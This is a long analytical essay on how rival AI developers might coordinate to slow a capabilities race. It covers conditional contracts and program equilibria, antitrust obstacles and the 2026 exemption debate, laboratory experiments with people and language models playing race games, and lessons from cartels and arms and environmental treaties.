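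Now suppose two signatures are enough. If A and B have signed, they hold back regardless of what C does, so C gets 1 by refusing and 0 by signing. Each developer would therefore prefer that the other two sign while it refuses. If they decide at the same time, without consulting each other, they may misjudge what the others will do. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each signs with probability two thirds. There is then a 30% chance that all three sign, a 44% chance that exactly two do, and a 26% chance that too few sign and everyone races.

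More generally, if a contract needs *m* signatures, the developer that provides the last one gains *mh* − *v* by signing. A developer that signs after the contract already has enough signatures loses *v* − *h*. With *v* = 3 and *h* = 2, a contract that requires two or more signatures can therefore attract exactly that number. The voluntary coalitions in the previous section never grew beyond two members because the rest would carry on without anyone who left, whereas a contract that lapses when a member leaves removes this incentive to leave.

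But if a contract needs every signature, any developer can veto it. If racing were worth 7 to C, it would prefer a general race and refuse to sign. A and B would get −3 each, although a contract between just those two would have given them −2 each.

The choice of threshold therefore depends on how likely developers are to refuse. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of refusing for its own reasons, and no more developers sign than the contract requires. If too few are willing to sign, all five race and get −7 each.

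| Signatures needed | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Chance that enough are willing | Average payoff, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −6 | −3 | Over 99.9% | −4.2 |
| Three | −4 | −1 | 99% | −2.8 |
| Four | −2 | 1 | 92% | −1.9 |
| All five | 0 | – | 59% | −2.9 |

Requiring four signatures is best here, even though it allows one free rider. If each developer had only a 1% chance of refusing, requiring all five signatures would be best, with an average payoff of −0.3.

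A contract that requires everyone to sign also works only if the developers won't settle for a smaller one. Suppose C refuses to sign the contract that needs all three. A and B would get −2 each by signing a smaller contract without C, and −3 each by racing. If C expects them to sign the smaller contract, it will refuse the larger one in the hope of getting 1. A and B could promise each other never to sign a smaller contract, but they could also release each other from that promise. The problem disappears if *v* is 5, because C then knows that A and B are not a viable coalition on their own.

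### Promises that depend on each other

If A promises to hold back if B does, and B promises the same about A, they can keep their promises either by both holding back or by both racing. Some other pairs of conditional promises are impossible to keep. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's.

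Their solution is to make each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment rather than on what the other does. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice, and if both hire one, the two sides cooperate.

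Kalai and colleagues prove that voluntary commitments of this sort can support a wide range of outcomes in any two-player game. The range is the same as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players only have to play once. The proof extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz had already proved a similar result for players who submit computer programs that can read one another's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so a player who submits any other program faces defection.

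His version for many players includes a punishment for each player. Each program compares the others with itself in a fixed order and helps punish the player who submitted the first one that differs. In the invented example, A, B and C would each submit the same program, which restrains if all three match and races if they don't. If C submitted something different, A and B would race, and C could get no more than −3. As with the folk theorem, unfair outcomes are also possible, including the one in which C races while A and B restrain.

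All of this assumes that players can see each other's commitments before anyone acts, and that the commitments determine what the players do. Tennenholtz's programs must also match exactly, so a harmless change of wording would set off a race. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other programs instead of comparing their text, and so respond the same way to programs that act alike. But a program that runs another program that runs the first one may never finish. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* offers a construction that finishes with more than two players, even if they hold private information.

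Developers can read a contract they have all signed, but they can't be sure it will hold. Suppose A is bound, while each of its two rivals is bound with probability *g* and otherwise finds a loophole and races. A's expected payoff is then −4(1 − *g*), compared with −3 in a general race, so the contract is worth having if *g* is above 1/4. For *N* developers, *g* must be above (*v* − *h*)/((*N* − 1)*h*), which is also the lowest discount factor at which the grim trigger works. The threshold is low in this invented example because a developer that restrains itself while the others race loses only 1 by doing so.

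### Proposals for AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate:

- high trust that the others will cooperate
- a shared upside if everyone does
- low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- low advantage from exploiting the others' cooperation
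- a shared downside if nobody cooperates

A conditional contract helps most with trust and exposure, because A owes nothing until the others are bound. It doesn't remove the advantage of staying out, since C still gains 1 by doing so when two signatures are enough. Askell and her co-authors leave open how the number of developers affects the problem.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a commitment that depends on test results. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability and add safeguards, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

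The plan has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they let a single auditor test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

A joint pause lets a developer report a dangerous result without being overtaken while it fixes the problem. A developer that is ahead and expects to lose revenue during the pause still has some reason to hide the result or choose easy tests. A developer that is far behind might welcome a pause that stops the leaders. A common auditor reduces both problems because developers no longer choose or run their own tests.

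Membership also becomes more burdensome as the group grows. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of failing in any quarter, at least one of three will fail in 27% of quarters, and at least one of five in 41%. Members might accept this burden if the failures revealed real dangers, but less readily if many were false alarms.

Han and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compare binding pledges with a rule that penalizes all risky behaviour. Such a rule can cause over-regulation, as in Han's other models, so they let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, with penalties only for those who sign and then break it. This gives socially beneficial results in every short race they consider, whether peers or an institution impose the penalties. The freedom not to sign does little harm if a careless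 developer mostly endangers its own winnings, as in Han's 2019 model, but in the invented example it would let C race.

Developers could also reward C for signing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model leaders who share technology with laggards in return for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons.

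In the invented example, C gains 1 by staying out of an agreement between A and B, while its restraint would be worth 2 to each of them. C would therefore join in exchange for technology worth more than 1 to it, and A and B would benefit if they lost less than 4 in total by sharing that technology.

C might take the technology and race anyway. If what it learns raises its private gain from racing from 3 to 5, its temptation to race grows from 1 to 3. A and B could limit this danger by giving C revocable access to a finished model on their own servers instead of the model's weights or the research behind it. Having more developers also complicates the bargain, because each leader would prefer that another leader give up its secrets, and a reward for stopping may encourage new companies to start.

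### When an agreement to slow down is unlawful

An agreement among competitors about how fast to improve their products may be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, the legality of such an agreement would depend largely on which of two tests a court applied. Courts treat price-fixing and bare restrictions on output as illegal *per se*, which means they are unlikely to accept any justification. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

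A promise to slow down together could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight think a court would treat companies very differently if they jointly invested in safety research but each set its own timetable.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low-priced work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection of opinions, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

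Others are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. He thinks the law protects such agreements as *ancillary restraints*, meaning restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, says the companies could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a side effect. That might help in court, but the commitment would be weaker because no company would have promised a particular delay.

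If rivals agree to cut off a developer for racing, their joint refusal to deal may also be an illegal *group boycott*. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), designers had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal even if the copying was unlawful. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to treat every such exclusion as automatically illegal, but groups that have market power or control something competitors need remain at greater risk. The leading AI developers and their chip suppliers could easily be such a group. A cloud company that decided by itself to drop a customer would face less legal risk, as would one that obeyed a government order.

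Companies that share a safety standard can also break the law if they agree not to exceed it. Clubic cites carmakers that worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that agreed on minimum safety tests would have to leave one another free to do more.

The agreements that would restrain developers most reliably also carry the greatest legal risk. A developer may legally slow down on its own and respond to what it sees its rivals do, so it can threaten to resume racing without a contract. A signed conditional contract is plainly an agreement. If every leading developer signs it, nobody can free ride, but customers also have no faster developer to turn to.

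### Exemptions and the law in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

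OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He may well be right, but agreeing on pace goes much further than discussing safety.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because he thinks the combination would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes a similar objection in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, saying that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. The objection is serious because a limit on progress that protects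 the public might also protect the companies already ahead. It would be weaker if smaller developers helped set the limit and an independent body could end it.

Officials have been more open to cooperation under existing law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement is a useful precedent for sharing test results or warnings about a dangerous capability, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

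Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. This could include a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One contributor favours guidance partly because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Others warn that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

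There is also no current general guidance on cooperation between competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One proposal they received would protect research collaborations with less than a 25% share of the market. That might help a few small developers, but probably not an agreement among the leaders, whose participation matters most.

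The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would also give a slowdown agreement only partial antitrust protection, according to Holland & Knight. The Act directs courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it reduces the damages owed by ventures that notify the government.

Another weakness of guidance from the agencies is that private plaintiffs can sue anyway. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a proposed class action that subscribers to AI services filed on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Their evidence includes an essay in which Amodei called for coordinated pacing and public replies from the heads of rival companies endorsing it. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI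 and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They say the agreement reduces the value of paid subscriptions.

The suit will test whether public statements of support can amount to an agreement. In November a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that procedural ruling didn't settle the question. If the plaintiffs win, even announcements could become legally risky. A law requiring every developer to pause, as in the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, would largely avoid the problem, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another.

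## Experiments with people and with language models as players

The models so far assume that developers work out their payoffs correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers can check this by paying people to play similar games. Most of these experiments are not about AI, but they test questions the models leave open, such as whether anyone will give up some of their own payoff to punish a defector.

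### People in a two-player AI race

The closest experiment to the subject is a two-player race by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. (Han also worked on the evolutionary race models in earlier sections.) They recruited people online, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small amount in an experimental currency:

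| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept what they had earned in each round.

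A race of nine rounds, the expected length, shows what was at stake. The table gives a player's expected earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, the players do far better if both always choose the safe option, but either can raise its earnings by about 70% with a single unsafe choice. At the lowest risk, the players gain nothing from mutual restraint, so that version is closer to a deadlock than to a dilemma.

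Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Players chose unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

They chose it more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

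The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that, for a player who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. In the planned regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose unsafe throughout.

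The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe next. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

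The game also differs from the AI race in that only a winner can suffer a setback, whereas no developer could escape a catastrophe by coming second. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always chooses unsafe therefore does better to lose on purpose. A player who chooses safe once in nine rounds loses the race but ends with about 17 units, compared with an expected 7 from choosing unsafe in every round.

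### Language models in races of up to five

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same race and extended it to five players, using the payoff formulas from Han's 2019 model. They also tested whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. It did much worse when it had to follow the race:

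- It worked out the current state correctly 37% of the time.
- It updated the state correctly after a new round 22% of the time.
- It calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

So a model can give a sensible-looking answer in every round without knowing who is winning. Its choices may also depend on how the game is presented. When Pham and colleagues gave the model a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They did not give the comprehension test to the models that played the larger races, so those models may have understood the game better or worse than this one.

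With two players, behaviour varied far more between models than it had between risk levels for people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of people, but it played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted hardly anything about GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

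Only two models played in larger groups, always against copies of themselves. Each figure below covers 30 races.

| Model | Unsafe play, three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play doesn't rise steadily with the number of players, even though the incentive for it grows. If everyone is safe, two players get 50 each from the prize and five get 20 each. A player who breaks the tie by being the only one to play unsafe can win all 100, so the gain from doing so, before accounting for any setback, rises from 50 with two players to 80 with five. Safe development also goes from earning 0.33 a round when three players all choose it to losing 0.2 when five do.

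However, these results provide very little evidence about what a fourth or fifth developer would do. The two models differ by at least 60 percentage points at every group size, while changing the group size shifts neither model's result by more than 11 points. Pham and colleagues also warn that adding players lengthens the instructions and changes the payoffs, and they had no matching two-player races for comparison.

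The language models' instructions affected their play more than anything else. Telling a model that it represented a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A language model that takes risks in such a game may therefore be doing what its prompt suggests. Among human players, measured risk appetite had almost no relation to unsafe play.

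Models also vary widely in games with a more realistic setting. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-party scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. In scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast made the choice that was best for both sides together 2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. Payoffs alone don't explain the models' choices. Cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting from a cooperative partner, yet Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less in stag hunts, 70% of the time, and the average across all models was only 57%, compared with 47% in prisoner's dilemmas.

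Language models' choices are poor evidence of what people would do, but they would matter directly if governments or companies let the models negotiate or relied on their advice. None of these studies puts three or more people in a race, and players in the AI race experiments could not punish a rival or sign an agreement. The best evidence on how three or more people compete, punish rivals and make agreements comes from older experiments on markets and shared resources.

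### Why four players find it harder than two

If developers are not allowed to agree on a slower pace, they might still reach one by watching each other. Economists have studied this kind of silent cooperation in laboratory markets, where each participant runs a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total production rises, so the firms would earn the most together if they all limited production.

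*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as in a one-shot equilibrium, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Playing for longer does not seem to help larger groups collude. Earlier researchers had found that markets that start out very competitive slowly become collusive over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium level throughout.

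One explanation is that there is more to gain from cheating in larger groups. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. The table compares a firm's profit with its share of the best joint profit, and gives the lowest discount factor at which a grim trigger would keep the firms colluding.

| Firms | Gain from cheating for one period | Loss per period once collusion ends | Lowest discount factor |
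|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 13% | 11% | 0.53 |
| Three | 33% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Four | 56% | 36% | 0.61 |
| Five | 80% | 44% | 0.64 |

As the number of firms grows, cheating becomes much more tempting, but the punishment also becomes worse, so the patience that collusion requires rises only slightly. That small rise can hardly explain why pairs often collude and groups of four never do. A likelier reason is that two players can signal to each other through their choices. If one produces less to show goodwill and the other follows, each can see what the other meant. With four firms, one firm's cut makes only a small difference to total output, and anyone who punishes a cheat also hurts the firms that were keeping their output low.

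In the invented example of A, B and C, restraint becomes easier to sustain in theory as more developers join. The laboratory markets suggest that a larger group may still fail to reach restraint, even when the incentives would support it. But firms that can talk to each other may do better, and AI developers often talk in public.

### Paying to punish

A group that can't restrain itself without communicating may do better if its members can punish one another. In theory nobody should want to pay to punish, because each member gains by leaving it to others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish anyway.

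Participants played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a joint project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens in that round, but a member who gave nothing while the others gave everything earned 44. Like the invented example, this is an N-person prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping tokens corresponds to racing.

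In half the rounds, members could see what each other member had given and then pay to reduce another member's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Further points cost progressively more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total. Some groups stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every round so that a punisher would almost never meet the same person again and could expect no later benefit from punishing.

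When participants could not punish each other, cooperation broke down, and between 53% and 75% of them contributed nothing in the final round. When punishment was allowed, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what participants had. In the groups with punishment that kept the same members throughout, 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the last round, even though there were no later rounds to benefit from. People punished free riders even when they could not gain from it, and they punished those who contributed least most heavily. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger.

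The experiment shows that second-order free riding is not inevitable, but it made punishment very easy. If one member keeps everything while the other three give everything, each of the three can pay one token to assign a punishment point. Together, the three points lower the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 31, less than it would have earned by cooperating. The punishers also know immediately and exactly how much each member kept. A cloud company that cuts off a large customer may lose far more relative to the damage it does, and it may have to act on uncertain evidence months later.

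When players can't punish each other, contributions can fall even if few players are completely selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but want to contribute somewhat less than the others do. If everyone aims a little below the average, the average falls from round to round. Something similar could happen if AI developers each promise to be about as careful as the rest of the industry, rather than to meet a fixed standard.

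### Retaliation and misdirected punishment

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punished members never learned who had punished them and could not retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage to each round, in which punished members could pay to punish whoever had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

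Punishing an AI developer seems likely to provoke retaliation. A company that loses its chip supply will know which supplier is responsible, and it can sue, take its business elsewhere or ask its government to respond. A state that penalises a foreign developer can expect penalties against its own developers. The clearest remedy is to give the power to punish to an authority that the targets can't easily hurt.

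Players also sometimes punish people who cooperate. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities. In some places, including Boston and Melbourne, people punished mainly those who gave less than they did. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who gave at least as much as the punisher. Where this was common, the option to punish did little or nothing to raise cooperation. With punishment available, participants in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average and those in Athens fewer than six.

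Some of this *antisocial punishment* may have been revenge by people who suspected that the high contributors had punished them earlier. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law, though the study doesn't show how companies from different countries would treat each other. The results are a reason not to assume that those with the power to sanction will want everyone to be careful. A developer that dislikes a safety standard could sanction rivals that promote it, which would weaken deterrence, as mistaken fines do.

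### Whether people accept a body that leaves someone out

Players can also set up their own authority. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), again with groups of four. In each round, players first said whether they would join a sanctioning body. Those who said yes learned how many had joined and voted on whether to create the body, and a single objection blocked it. If it was created, its members had to contribute fully, while outsiders could keep their tokens and still benefit from the project.

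Standard theory allows for a body that covers only some of the players, as long as they form a viable coalition. Participants often created bodies that covered all four players, and these raised both cooperation and earnings. But participants were mostly unwilling to create a body that let somebody free ride, even when refusing left the potential members with less money.

If developers behave like this, A and B would refuse a pact that leaves C free to race, even though each would get −2 under the pact and −3 in a general race. Refusing would leave them worse off if no one could influence C. It would be useful if C could be persuaded to join, because C could no longer count on A and B to settle for a pact without it.

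Companies may care less about fairness than people in a laboratory do, because their investors would presumably prefer −2 to −3. But a chief executive who has to explain why a rival is free to take the company's customers may find a partial pact as hard to accept as the students did.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

None of these games includes a catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, added one. Players in groups of ten exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges, then decided how much to contribute to a common effort. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

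Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and groups almost always suffered the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, with a known threshold, did much less harm.

The reason is that one more unit achieves less when the threshold is uncertain. If the group knows it needs 150 units and has 149, the last unit saves everyone from the whole loss. Each member therefore wants to contribute if the others do, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Its benefit to the contributor is a hundredth of the loss, which may be less than the unit costs. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

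This result weakens the argument that fear of catastrophe will by itself turn the AI race into a stag hunt. Developers don't know at what level of capability a model becomes uncontrollable, and estimates differ widely. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that convincing developers that the danger is enormous may increase cooperation less than finding out where it starts. A clear line set by agreement, such as a limit on the computing power of a training run, would help much less if developers believed they could cross it without causing the disaster.

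### Role-played AI races

Role-playing exercises allow more players and more kinds of action, but give researchers less control. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors, describes one such game, Intelligence Rising, and draws on 43 sessions over four years. Participants play leaders of governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and negotiate with each other. Facilitators decide the outcomes.

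According to the facilitators, races between players repeatedly made the situation more dangerous, and good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity and conflicts between the goals of companies and their governments also mattered a great deal.

These accounts are useful mainly for showing what the simpler games leave out. Participants in a laboratory market cannot steal each other's technology, and no government takes over a firm partway through. The accounts are weak evidence that agreements work or fail, because the sessions had no comparison groups and the people who ran the game also wrote about it. If facilitators believe that racing leads to disaster, their rulings will tend to produce disasters when players race.

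### From £2 to a frontier training run

Most of the people in the controlled experiments were students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and managers may behave differently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion in markets with two firms than with three when participants couldn't communicate, but the difference was not significant in their sample of managers.

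Higher stakes may make people more cautious or less. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race treated a maximum risk of 90% much like one of 60%, but they could lose only a few pounds. A developer's leaders would probably consider a similar difference in the chance of a catastrophe more carefully. They would also give up far more than £2 by letting a rival win. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger, so their percentages should not serve as forecasts for AI companies.

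Differences between conditions in an experiment probably carry over to AI developers better than the exact percentages do, as long as the cause of the difference would also be present among developers. Four parties have more trouble than two understanding each other without talking, whether they are students or companies. The effect of an uncertain threshold follows from arithmetic that would apply to any developer that counts only its own losses. The willingness to punish others at a loss to oneself depends on anger, which a company with lawyers and shareholders may not act on.

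Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to remove any material benefit from punishing, but companies can gain from it. Developers meet the same few rivals year after year, with no known last round, and can build a reputation for responding to defection. They can also sign contracts and hire inspectors. In these respects the experiments may understate what developers could achieve.

A final difference is that researchers can observe dozens of groups and consider an experiment a success if most of them cooperate, while there is only one group of frontier developers. The outcome for AI depends on whether that group cooperates and, if a single unsafe training run could cause a catastrophe, on what its least careful member does. An average contribution of 95% would be an excellent result in Fehr and Gächter's game, but the average would also be 95% if 19 of 20 developers held back completely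 and the last one raced.

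## What cartels, arms treaties and environmental treaties show

Companies and governments have often agreed to restrain themselves even though each stood to gain by cheating, and the stakes were far higher than in any laboratory experiment. Four of these cases involved at least three rivals and are well documented.

| Agreement | Parties | What they limited | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| International price cartels | Usually fewer than ten firms | Prices, output or sales territories | 3.7 to 10 years on average, depending on the study |
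| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Battleships and aircraft carriers | 1923 to 1936 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About two dozen at first, now every country | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Since 1989 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | About 190 states, five of which may keep nuclear weapons | The spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 |

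These cases are well known partly because the agreements lasted long enough for people to study them. Attempts that collapsed within weeks mostly left no records, so the cases can't show how often rivals succeed at coordinating. They are more useful for learning why agreements broke down after they formed.

### Price cartels

Cartels are a hard test of coordination because their members usually can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. Many cartels last for years anyway. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies covering more than a century and found that some cartels collapsed within months while others survived for decades. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average. Antitrust action ended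 almost 80% of them, sometimes because a member confessed in return for leniency, so some might otherwise have lasted longer.

Cheating broke up fewer cartels than the theory of repeated games might suggest. In the 19 industries where Levenstein and Suslow had detailed case studies, new competitors caused just over a third of the breakdowns, disputes over terms about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. The share attributed to cheating is higher in larger samples, but it also includes disagreements among members.

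Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By mid-1994 the cartel's members had decided that their agreement was no longer worth keeping.

Levenstein and Suslow found no effect of the number of members on how long the 81 cartels lasted, although the cartels ranged from two to 35 members. This is surprising because, in theory, the members of a larger cartel need to be more patient for it to last. In an older American sample, 52% of cartels with up to ten firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones.

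A fifth AI developer could still make a difference. Two or three firms may keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and those cases wouldn't appear in the data. Large cartels also tended to have help from a trade association or a government. In the laboratory markets, groups of four or more couldn't talk and never colluded, so perhaps large groups can cooperate but need an organisation to do it.

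Much of what these organisations did made breaches visible. About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices. Several European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the combined totals, so each firm could calculate its own market share without seeing its rivals' individual figures. About 80% also divided up territories or customers. Hoffmann-La Roche could check for cheating in vitamin B2 using Japanese export statistics, because only one cartel member produced the vitamin in Japan.

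A third of the cartels had rules for compensation. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that sold well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the firms that had sold too little. Cartels with such rules were less likely to collapse by themselves. Members of 19% of the cartels retaliated against a suspected cheat, and those cartels were more likely to collapse.

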